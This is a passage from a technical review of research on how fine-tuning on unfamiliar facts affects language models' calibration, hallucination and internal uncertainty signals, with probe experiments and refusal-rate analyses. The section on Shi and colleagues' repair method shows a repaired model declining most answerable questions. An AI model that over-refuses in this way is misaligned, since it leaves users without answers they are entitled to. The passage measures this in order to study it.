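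Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take both images and text, and found that after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on unknown facts. General post-training combines demonstrations, preference scores, examples of abstention and a new prompt format, and only some of the demonstrations contain facts the model doesn't know. Any of these could explain why a chat model is overconfident. To isolate the effect of unknown facts, an experimenter has to vary their share and keep the rest of the training fixed.

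### Fine-tuning data split by what the model knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into known and unknown using the SLiCK framework and built fine-tuning sets of equal size, from entirely unknown to entirely known. Their main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The more known questions the training set contained, the worse the expected calibration error (ECE) became, and replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to worsen it. This goes against what the guessing conjecture might lead one to expect. The trend also appeared in three other models and on medical questions that required a written answer.

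The training curves suggest why. When the model was trained on known data, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising because raising the probability of answers the model already got right still lowered the loss. With unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on unknown data (AUROC 0.85) than in the one trained on known data (0.77).

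Fitting a single temperature did little to improve these models' calibration. After ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, it reduced the ECE only from 0.112 to 0.099. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.025, with slightly higher accuracy, by discouraging extreme confidence during training, but only for examples the model already seemed to know. These results support their account of the cause. They also mean that the RLHF result does not carry over to all fine-tuning, and that some overconfidence is not just a uniform scaling of the logits.

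The finding does not refute the conjecture, which concerns unknown facts that the training does not teach. Accuracy on those facts should stay near zero however long the training lasts, so any rise in confidence on them increases calibration error. The finding comes from starting models that were already instruction-tuned, tested on ordinary benchmark questions, which mix facts the model knows with facts it does not. A model can have a low ECE on such a mixture and still be badly overconfident on the unknown facts, if it is underconfident elsewhere or if the unknown facts are a small share of the questions. The questions were also multiple choice. A model with no idea of the answer picks the right one of four options about a quarter of the time, so if it never gets a question right under repeated sampling, it probably has a firm preference for a wrong option. Training on such questions therefore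 corrects mistakes as well as adding facts.

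## What fine-tuning on unknown facts does to a model's answers

The guessing conjecture lacked controlled experiments until 2024, when two were published that most later work builds on. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, changed the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the training data. Both groups measured only the models' outputs, so their results are indirect evidence about the internal signal.

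### Unknown facts do harm once the model learns them

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2 on closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. Each training set held 6,142 questions with true answers, drawn from twelve relations such as "Where is X located?". SLiCK, the repeated-sampling procedure, had sorted the questions by what the model knew. The sets differed only in their share of Unknown questions, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers kept that share the same for every relation within a set, because otherwise a set with more unknown facts might also have had more questions about places of birth.

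Training ran for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then the model had fitted both the Known and the Unknown examples, though it learned the Unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned more of the Unknown examples, and it fell further when they made up a larger share of the training data.

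A set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the drop might have come from the shortage of known facts. To check, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on the rest. With early stopping this made almost no difference, but after 50 epochs the models trained without unknown facts did clearly better. Unknown facts that a model has seen but not yet learned therefore seem nearly harmless.

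Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a linear model to accuracy at different points in training:

$$\text{accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{kn}}\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}+\beta_{\text{unk}}\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model answers correctly at that point. The coefficients are in percentage points, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula accounts for.

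| Test questions | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_{\text{kn}}$ | $\beta_{\text{unk}}$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relations as in training | 36.9 | 7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
| Seven other relations | 36.2 | 3.2 | −3.0 | 0.95 |

Learning unknown facts lowers accuracy about as much as learning known facts raises it. According to the formula, a model that has fitted a training set of only known facts scores 44.2% on the relations it trained on, compared with 28.6% if the facts were all unknown. On the other seven relations, the scores are 39.4% and 33.2%. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore cause errors about who founded a company, although the drop on these other relations is less than half as large.

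The straight line may be partly due to the even spread of unknown facts across relations. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth. They taught some of these people to a model, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, by further pretraining and withheld the others, so they knew which facts were new to it. When they replaced all the training facts about one attribute with unknown ones, accuracy on known test facts about that attribute fell by more than half. As the replaced share grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply. It fell much sooner if they also removed the known examples of that attribute. Evidently, a few known examples of the same kind protect accuracy considerably, an effect that a formula based only on totals cannot capture.

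Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one knowledge category at a time. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on the whole test set and on its HighlyKnown questions, which the starting model had answered correctly with all ten prompts.

| Training set | All questions, early stop | HighlyKnown, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
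| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

When training stopped early, the model trained only on unknown facts had learned little beyond the format and still answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.8% correctly. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced this effect in newer models and attributed it to interference between new and stored facts. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, even though HighlyKnown facts look like the safer choice, perhaps because MaybeKnown facts give the model practice in recalling facts it holds less firmly.

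These results establish the harm to known facts, but they don't directly test the original conjecture. Every training example demonstrated an answer, and the starting model had only been pretrained, so it had no habit of declining to answer that the training could remove. In a smaller experiment that comes closer, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to each Unknown training question with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the true answer to every question answered all the test questions and got 43.0% right.

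The relabelled model clearly declined questions selectively, since declining at random would have left its accuracy on the rest near 43%. But it correctly answered only $0.587\times0.618\approx36\%$ of all test questions, about 7 points fewer than the other model, so it must have declined some questions that it could have answered.

Longer training did not hurt this model in the same way. After 50 epochs it still got 61.8% of its attempted questions right, though it attempted slightly fewer (55.6%). Over the same period, the accuracy of the model trained on true answers fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Both models had seen the same unfamiliar questions equally often, so the damage probably comes from learning the new answers rather than from exposure to unfamiliar names.

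### Keeping the questions and changing the labels

Kang and colleagues made relabelling the centre of their study. Their proposal starts from what training rewards when a model has no useful association between a question and its answer. The model can still lower its loss by learning which responses tend to go with unfamiliar questions in general. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". Suppose $n_y$ of the $N$ unfamiliar training examples have the response $y$. The best single distribution to predict for all of them minimises

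$$-\sum_y n_y\log P(y)$$

and the minimum lies at $P(y)=n_y/N$, the frequencies in the unfamiliar examples. If the model learns this rule during fine-tuning, it should fall back on the same distribution when it meets a new unfamiliar question.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on academic subjects. Before fine-tuning, they prompted the pretrained model with a few solved examples and recorded the probability it gave to the correct letter. They counted a question as unfamiliar if this probability was below about 0.70 (a negative logarithm above 0.36). Half of the training examples were unfamiliar.

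In one training set, the target letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for both the familiar and unfamiliar halves. In the other, the familiar half was the same, but the targets for the unfamiliar half were 50% B and 50% C. Kang and colleagues then graded test questions by unfamiliarity and plotted the results separately for each correct letter. On familiar questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly spread targets approached 25% for each letter, and the other model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

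Training would not have favored this in a model that could not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar questions. Such a model would have done best by averaging over both halves of the training data, giving 37.5% each to B and C and 12.5% each to A and D.

Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA to test written answers. The pretrained model answered each question twelve times, and they counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They compared three ways of labelling the same kind of training data.

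| Training labels | Replies to familiar test questions | Replies as questions become less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | mostly correct | more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions only | mostly correct | more and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | some answers, some "I don't know" | abstention does not increase |

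The version that Kang and colleagues published in 2025 repeats the TriviaQA experiments with Mistral 7B and finds the same pattern.

Both cut-offs are looser than SLiCK's. A question the model answers correctly five times out of twelve counts as "unfamiliar" here, but SLiCK would not label it Unknown. The experiments therefore compare questions the model answers reliably with questions it often or always gets wrong. The grading helps because the shift in behaviour was greatest at the unfamiliar end of the scale.

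Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. In one version, abstaining also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. With four options, a random guess is worth

$$0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$$

on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models trained with the costly abstention increasingly guessed, and those with the free one increasingly abstained. Kang and colleagues had first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to abstain part of the time, 50% on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA, so reinforcement learning did not have to create that response. But both versions started from such a model, so the difference between them came from the rewards.

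Kang and colleagues also trained models to judge whether a given answer was correct. If the unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, the model came to rate answers to new unfamiliar questions as correct, and if they were all false, it came to rate those answers as false. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions can therefore affect which letter a model chooses, which phrase it writes or what score it gives, so the difference doesn't seem to depend on any particular way of responding.

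### From the replies to an internal cue

Changing the labels on unfamiliar examples changed the replies to new unfamiliar questions but had little effect on the replies to familiar ones. The model could not have memorised which test questions to treat as unfamiliar, because they were new. Something in its computation, here called the cue, must therefore differ between the two kinds of question.

This supports the explanation that models guess confidently because fine-tuning changed their output policy. A model with the cue can learn to respond to it with "I don't know" or with a made-up answer, depending on what the training data demonstrates. When a model fine-tuned on true answers later invents a plot for an obscure television series, it may still have the cue but be answering the way it learned to from unfamiliar training examples.

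In the TriviaQA experiment, two of the training sets contained equally many "I don't know" labels, but only the model whose labels coincided with unfamiliarity abstained more on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues point to earlier work on ordinary neural networks, without pretraining, whose predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become more unusual. Such a network needs no representation of its own ignorance, because it gives an average response when its evidence for any answer weakens. But that average reflects the training data as a whole, so it cannot explain the difference between the two TriviaQA models.

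A subtler version is still possible, in which the model says "I don't know" whenever no answer gets much support, without a separate feature for not knowing. The strength of that support would still be an internal uncertainty signal as defined here, because it would separate known from unknown questions. The signal would be easy to disrupt, since any training that raised the support for wrong answers would weaken it.

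A more serious problem is that the cue is clearest in models trained to use it. Training on abstention labels rewards a model for separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, so fine-tuning could have strengthened the cue or even created it from other information. Training on true answers to TriviaQA questions may do less to preserve the cue. The model trained this way answered every question, so its replies alone don't show whether it still had the cue.

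The multiple-choice model trained on evenly spread letters provides some evidence, the study's best, that a signal of uncertainty can survive training that only demonstrates answers. Its training involved no abstention and half of its training examples were unfamiliar, yet its predictions still became more even on new unfamiliar questions. Its output probabilities therefore kept a signal of uncertainty, much as Gao's argument about imitation predicts.

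The blind guess is useful to a model only until it memorises its unfamiliar training examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model eventually memorises them, and that its accuracy on known questions declines as it does. Once the model has memorised them, treating unfamiliar questions as a separate group no longer lowers the loss. The inference from Kang and colleagues' results is therefore strongest for the early part of training, before most of the decline in accuracy.

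### Rare names and unknown facts

Even if the cue survives, it may reflect only how rare a name is, not whether the model knows the answer. Models tend to fail on subjects that their training text seldom mentions, so a model could do fairly well by abstaining whenever a name is rare. Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by the model's performance rather than by how often names appear, but the two are correlated in trivia.

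A model can lack a particular fact about a famous person and know one about an obscure subject. PaLM 2, for example, named the founder of Science of Mind every time. A model that relied on a subject's rarity would confidently answer a question about LeBron James even if it did not know the answer, and would decline the one about Science of Mind even if it did. A test of whether models rely on rarity or on what they know would need enough questions of both kinds. Kang and colleagues' grading by unfamiliarity does not separate the two explanations.

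The multiple-choice results are some evidence against a cue based only on names, because many MMLU questions concern mathematics, law or science and do not depend on a named person or place. But the cue on MMLU might be general difficulty, which seemed to explain most of P(IK)'s success when Kadavath and colleagues compared two similar models.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, show that fine-tuning on obscure names can leave a model less accurate than fine-tuning on popular ones. They built two training sets with the same three relations and the same three answers: every country was the USA, every sport soccer and every occupation actor. The sets differed only in how popular the names were, judged by Wikipedia page counts. For example, the popular set included a question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the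 obscure set included one about the occupation of Edwin Wallock. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on popular names scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure names scored 37.4%.

Facts about obscure names are usually poorly known, so this experiment does not fully separate rarity from ignorance either. A simulation by Ghosal and colleagues separates them better. They pretrained a small model on artificial facts, some much more frequent than others, until it could recall all of them in the format of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the rarer facts still gave accuracy about 10 points lower than fine-tuning on the common ones. None of the facts were new to the model, so fine-tuning on weakly stored facts is enough to lower accuracy.

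Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions does not change how often a name appeared in pretraining. An internal signal that tracks how rare a name is could easily survive fine-tuning and still separate most known questions from most unknown ones, even if the model had lost any more specific information about which facts it has. A probe that succeeds after fine-tuning therefore needs a test on names that were similarly common in pretraining before anyone can conclude that the model still represents which facts it lacks.

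### Why accuracy cannot settle it

Accuracy is least informative on the unknown questions whose answers were not taught in fine-tuning, which are the ones that matter most here. The starting model gets these questions wrong by definition, and fine-tuning hardly changes that. The fine-tuned model will score close to zero on them whether it still registers them as unknown and guesses anyway or has come to treat them as known.

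On known questions accuracy can fall, but for several reasons. Ghosal and colleagues' theory describes one that leaves the stored facts alone. In a transformer with a single layer, they define the *salience* of a fact with name $s$, relation $r$ and answer $a$ as

$$S(s,r,a)=\phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

where $\phi$ gives the fixed vector for each token and $W_V$ is the weight matrix that stores the facts. Salience measures how strongly the name by itself points to the right answer. When the model reads a question, it divides its attention between the name and the wording that indicates the relation. It answers wrongly if the attention on the name falls to $d/S$ or below, for some constant $d$.

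Fine-tuning changes how the model divides attention between the name and the wording of a question. If the name helps less than the wording in predicting a training answer, as tends to happen with weakly stored facts, the update moves attention from the name to the wording. Other questions about the same relation share that wording, so the model also attends less to the names in them. For example, take $d=1$ and two facts with salience 2 and 10, which the model gets right only if attention on the name is above 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. If training lowers that attention from 0.6 to 0.3, the model gets the weaker fact wrong and the stronger one right, although $W_V$ has not changed. For the weaker fact, it gives a plausible answer for the relation, such as "actor" for an occupation, instead of the stored one.

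Larger models show signs of the same process. Ghosal and colleagues found that a Llama model's attention to names was lower after training on the obscure set than after training on the popular one. Dang and colleagues found that attention to names fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and that larger drops were associated with more errors. When they added a small number of known facts late in training, attention recovered and most of the errors disappeared. The added facts did not include the test facts, so the model must still have stored many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

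A loss of attention to names could also affect the uncertainty signal. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names are active on the name. If the model attends less to the name when it begins its answer, less of that information may reach the computation that determines whether it answers or declines. Researchers could then find the signal intact at the name's last token but weaker at the question's last token, although the model's accuracy does not depend on which token they probe.

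## Fine-tuning on HotpotQA: the probe still works when the model stops declining

Kang and colleagues had to infer an internal cue from a model's replies. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to express its awareness of what it knows, but not the awareness itself. This is the most direct claim in the literature that a confident model has changed only its output policy. The probe results are consistent with this claim, but the probes detect false premises rather than missing facts.

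### Probes before and after fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that declines some questions. They fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, using two methods, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

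The probe questions came from FalseQA, a dataset of 2,365 question pairs introduced in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). One question in each pair has a false premise, such as "List a software that is developed by Edison." The other is edited to make the premise true, here by replacing Edison with Bill Gates. Shi and colleagues labeled the two kinds unanswerable and answerable, and trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of each layer to tell them apart.

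Retrained and transferred probes both had a high AUROC across layers, and full fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The main text has plots of these curves but no AUROC values for individual layers, so small drops are hard to judge.

The transferred probe's result is stronger evidence, since a retrained probe might have found a new direction. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) also makes this result plausible. It studied small artificial worlds in which the researchers knew exactly which distinctions a task needed, and found that models usually retained information that the later reward ignored. However, its theory does not imply the same retention under supervised training, which Shi and colleagues used.

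The AUROC could also be high even if fine-tuning had shifted all the questions' scores towards "answerable", because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The paper does not report how many questions the transferred probe put on each side of its original threshold, which would have settled this.

### Bringing abstention back

Shi and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned model to answer "I don't know" where appropriate. Its honesty score on FalseQA recovered substantially within 60 gradient updates. They took this as a sign that the underlying ability had survived.

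Their own repair, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration, involves no further training. It resets some neurons, roughly rows of the weight matrices, to their values in the starting model. To choose them, Shi and colleagues estimate how much each neuron matters on 128 honesty examples and on 128 HotpotQA examples. The estimate is the average squared gradient of the loss,

$$s=\mathbb E\big[(\partial\mathcal L/\partial W)^2\big]$$

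which approximates an entry of the Fisher information matrix and is large where a small change in the weight would affect the loss a lot. They then rank neurons by

$$r=s^{\text{hon}}\log\frac{s^{\text{hon}}}{s^{\text{task}}}$$

A neuron with importance 4 for honesty and 1 for HotpotQA scores about 5.5, while one with importance 10 for both scores zero. The method takes the highest-scoring half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps them only in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved them furthest. This selects $0.5\times0.4$, or 20%, of the parameters.

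The reset neurons now sit beside neurons that still have their fine-tuned values, and the mismatch distorts the layer's output. A compensation step reduces the distortion. Let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which fine-tuning moved neuron $k$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the layer's output and the starting model's output on the honesty examples. The adjustment for neuron $k$ is

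$$c_k=\frac{\delta_k}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}\,H^{-1}_{:,k}$$

The method adds up these adjustments over all the neurons it left alone and applies the total to the ones it reset.

Shi and colleagues report two scores. The *refusal gap* is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines minus the share of answerable ones it declines. The F1 score balances the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines against the share of its refusals that are warranted. The table shows both scores as percentages, averaged over five benchmarks, for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA.

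| Neurons reset | Compensation | F1 | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| Random | no | 54.2 | 23.0 |
| Selected | no | 66.0 | 33.1 |
| Random | yes | 65.4 | 36.3 |
| Selected | yes | 72.8 | 42.6 |

Choosing the neurons clearly helps, but random neurons with compensation already achieve almost two thirds of the full improvement in F1 and nearly half of the improvement in the gap. After fine-tuning on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, they achieve half of the improvement in the gap. So the evidence that a small, specific set of neurons governs the expression of honesty is weaker than the method's name suggests.

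The repair also can't show that the signal survived fine-tuning, because it copies weights from the starting model. If fine-tuning had damaged the signal, putting back a fifth of the old weights might have restored it. The compensation step is even designed to reproduce the starting model's activations on the honesty examples. Better evidence would come from a repair that used only the fine-tuned model's own states, for instance by making the model decline whenever a transferred probe gave a high score.

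### Declining more often or more selectively

The F1 score has a weakness that affects the whole comparison. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions the model declines and $a$ the share of answerable ones. With equally many questions of each kind,

$$F_1=\frac{2u}{1+u+a}$$

A model that declines every question has $u=a=1$ and an F1 of 67%. One rival method, which mixed abstention examples into the HotpotQA training, must have declined nearly every question in FalseQA, since it scored 67.05% with a refusal gap of only 2.3 points.

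Since the gap is $u-a$, the two published scores determine both refusal rates. The table gives these rates for the three benchmarks in UnknownBench, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. NEC contains the same questions about real and invented things, and RefuNQ replaces a noun in real search queries with an invented word. All three sets are balanced or very nearly so, and the calculation assumes that Shi and colleagues kept them that way.

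| Benchmark | Model | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | fine-tuned | 50% | 26% | 0.62 |
| FalseQA | repaired | 89% | 71% | 0.66 |
| NEC | fine-tuned | 24% | 10% | 0.57 |
| NEC | repaired | 82% | 46% | 1.01 |
| RefuNQ | fine-tuned | 20% | 3% | 1.07 |
| RefuNQ | repaired | 79% | 41% | 1.03 |

The last column, $d'=z(u)-z(a)$, measures selectivity separately from the overall tendency to decline. Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. If a model declines whenever some normally distributed score passes a threshold, moving the threshold changes $u$ and $a$ but not $d'$.

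On FalseQA and RefuNQ, the repair hardly changed $d'$. It made the model decline far more questions, whether or not they were answerable, including 71% of the FalseQA questions with true premises. The model became clearly more selective only on NEC. Some refusals of answerable questions in RefuNQ may be justified, because the model won't know the answers to all the original search queries, but that justification is weak for FalseQA.

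This supports part of Shi and colleagues' conclusion. After HotpotQA training, the model still declined half of the false-premise questions and was about as selective on them as the repaired model. It was mainly less willing to decline than the repaired model, as one would expect if fine-tuning changed the output policy. But the published comparison leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning itself caused this shift in the threshold for declining.

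The figures also change how the quick recovery can be interpreted. Training on 5,000 abstention examples raised the FalseQA F1 from 56.5% to 68.6%, while the refusal gap fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 points. F1 on FalseQA can therefore rise mostly because the model has learned to say "I don't know" more often. Without the two refusal rates at each step, the 60-update result doesn't show more than that.

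### Whether the model ever used the signal

Fine-tuning can only have suppressed the expression of a signal if the starting model expressed it, and an experiment on the same starting model gives reason to doubt that it did. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further fine-tuning. On the SelfAware benchmark, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. But the model declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and, by the post's counts, 27% of the answerable ones.

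What a probe could detect therefore differed from what the model did before any training on HotpotQA. Along the probe's direction, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further toward the unanswerable side than those it declined. One would expect the opposite if the model had used this direction to decide when to abstain.

Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model has a refusal gap of 51 points on SelfAware, even though fine-tuning was supposed to have made it less honest than the model in the post. The prompts and the methods for recognising a refusal probably explain much of this. SelfAware also takes some of its answerable questions from HotpotQA. Training on HotpotQA may have taught the model to answer that kind of question in particular, which would widen the gap even if the model used no uncertainty signal.

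An intervention can test whether a model uses a direction. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a direction for unanswerability partly by checking which candidates changed the model's behaviour, and showed that moving the hidden states along it makes a model abstain. Repeating this intervention with the same direction before and after HotpotQA training would properly test the claim about expression. If it makes the starting model abstain but not the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning has stopped the signal from affecting the answer. If both models abstain, the signal still affects the answer, and fine-tuning has changed the threshold or the signal itself.

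Liu and colleagues found another mismatch between signal and behaviour. The pretrained Llama 2 7B declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so it hardly distinguished them in its replies. The chat version declined 25.5% and 10.1%. But the entropy of the next token after the question differed more between answerable and unanswerable questions in the pretrained models than in the chat models. General post-training made the replies more selective while this signal became weaker, the reverse of what Shi and colleagues describe. The chat format may explain part of the change, since a chat model often opens its replies the same way whatever the question.

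### A false premise is not a missing fact

The questions in FalseQA are unanswerable because their premises are false, which has little to do with gaps in a model's knowledge. Hu and colleagues asked several large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered yes, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it answered no. Most of the models showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues concluded that models fail on such questions because false premises are rare in ordinary text, rather than because the models lack the facts.

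PaLM 2 never correctly answered the question of where Benedict is, which has an answer that the model lacks. The tiger question is different because the model has the fact that shows it has no answer. A probe on FalseQA tests whether hidden states reflect a conflict between a question and a fact the model has. Fine-tuning could leave that signal intact and still erase the one that separates facts the model has from facts it lacks.

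Evidence is mixed on whether different kinds of unanswerability share a direction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* trained probes on six datasets covering three kinds: maths problems with a quantity missing, passages that omit the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. Probes transferred well within a kind, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.97. But a probe trained on SelfAware was near chance on one set of maths problems (0.46 to 0.57), despite being almost perfect on SelfAware itself. Removing the part of the hidden state that word features could predict raised this AUROC to nearly 0.8 in three of six models, so it is still unclear whether the directions are separate. None of the six datasets was built around real facts that the tested model doesn't know.

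Plausible errors may be harder to detect than absurd premises. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues) argues that when a model produces a false answer from associations it learned in pretraining, its internal processing resembles that of correct recall. A model that places Benedict in Texas may be making that kind of error, and a probe that flags the tiger question as odd could easily miss it.

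The control is a test on known and unknown questions of the same form. One could take the question "Where is X located?", sort the places with SLiCK, match them for how often their names appear in text, and run both probes on places left out of the fine-tuning data. Applying the unchanged FalseQA probe to these questions would also help. If it failed on them even in the starting model, its success after fine-tuning would not be evidence about missing facts.

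NEC comes closer to this than FalseQA. It puts real and invented names into the same templates, so the question about the main predators of "Ruksoup" has a counterpart about a real animal. Shi and colleagues used NEC to measure refusals, but they trained the probes in their main experiment on FalseQA. NEC is still imperfect because an invented name may look odd in a way that an obscure real one does not.

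### How much the wording gives away

A probe may also succeed because answerable and unanswerable questions are worded differently. This is a serious problem for SelfAware and KUQ, another of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks. Word features separate the two kinds of question as well in KUQ as in SelfAware, and in *Knowing When Not to Answer* a word-frequency classifier trained on either set still reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. The answerable questions in both sets come from trivia collections, while other people wrote the unanswerable ones separately, so the classifier can recognise the source.

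FalseQA is better protected against surface cues. Hu and colleagues had annotators turn each false-premise question into a true-premise one with as few changes as possible, and the two groups have almost the same average length (10.6 and 10.4 tokens). In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, the word-frequency classifier failed on the two datasets with pairs built in a similar way, scoring 0.24 and 0.48.

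Hu and colleagues' own results also suggest that classifying FalseQA questions requires some knowledge of the world. They trained models of several sizes on the task. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, reached 65% accuracy, and the best, an 11-billion-parameter model called MACAW, reached 87%. If a few telltale words were enough to classify the questions, the small model should have done better.

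That only partly supports the claim about honesty. It is common knowledge that Edison did not write software, and any competent reader of English could use that fact, so a fair baseline should be more capable than a list of word frequencies. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) show why this matters in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They trained a small network on a model's frozen last-layer states to predict whether its answers were correct. General-purpose sentence embeddings, which come from separate models built to represent text, did about as well as the model's own states.

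In another of their tests, Mistral 7B learned to predict LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Like Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models, these results raise doubt about how much of a probe's score is specific to the model it reads.

HotpotQA training should not make a model forget what Edison did or stop representing the meaning of a question, so a probe that depends on these things should survive almost any moderate fine-tuning. Embeddings from an unrelated model would provide the baseline for showing that something more specific survives. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a metric for this purpose that estimates how much of the success on a dataset comes from the question alone.

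*Knowing When Not to Answer* ran a related control on SelfAware. It removed everything in the hidden states that word features could predict, and a probe on the remainder still reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. So the hidden states contain more than vocabulary, even on a dataset with strong word cues. But the study did not test FalseQA or compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the remainder may still reflect meaning that any capable model could extract.

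### What sixty updates can show

Fast recovery is evidence of a preserved ability only if a model that never had the ability would take longer to learn it. Hu and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing this. Before training, MACAW rebutted 8.7% of false premises and OPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, rebutted 5.0%. After at most a few hundred updates on 256 pairs of questions, MACAW rebutted 81.3% and OPT rebutted 62.5%.

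These models had almost no habit of rebutting to recover, but they quickly learned one. At first they overdid it, labelling about a fifth to a quarter of ordinary science questions as tricky. Repeating 20 to 32 ordinary questions during training cut that to 1.8% in both models. Shi and colleagues saw similarly fast learning, with some excess caution, in a model that had supposedly kept its honesty.

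Confidence estimates show a similar pattern. Kapoor and colleagues found that prompting alone gave poor estimates of whether a model's open-ended answers were correct. Training on about 1,000 graded answers beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped little beyond about 5,000. A model trained this way also gave lower confidence to SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which were unlike its training questions. But on open-ended questions, a probe on frozen states did noticeably worse than training that could adjust the model's internal features. Brief training can therefore improve the internal signal as well as connect it to the output.

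Training can also improve a model's self-assessment well beyond its starting level. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) measured how well models' statements about whether they knew an answer matched their actual success, again with a $d'$ score. Open models scored poorly before training. After training, a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters scored 1.02, higher than any proprietary model in the comparison. The model had not assessed itself this well before, so the improvement can't be a return to earlier behaviour.

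*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) gives more support to Shi and colleagues. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with the uncertainty in its answer probabilities on a separate run. In the other, it chose whether to answer a question or delegate it. The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA training.

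Training on the delegation task also improved confidence reports, although the task had only two labels, answer and delegate. The directions for reported confidence aligned with those for certainty about the answer, and changing the hidden states along the relevant directions altered the reports while mostly preserving accuracy. This is good evidence that a little training can connect an existing signal to a new kind of response. The states behind the reports also came to contain more information about uncertainty during training, so this new connection was not the only change.

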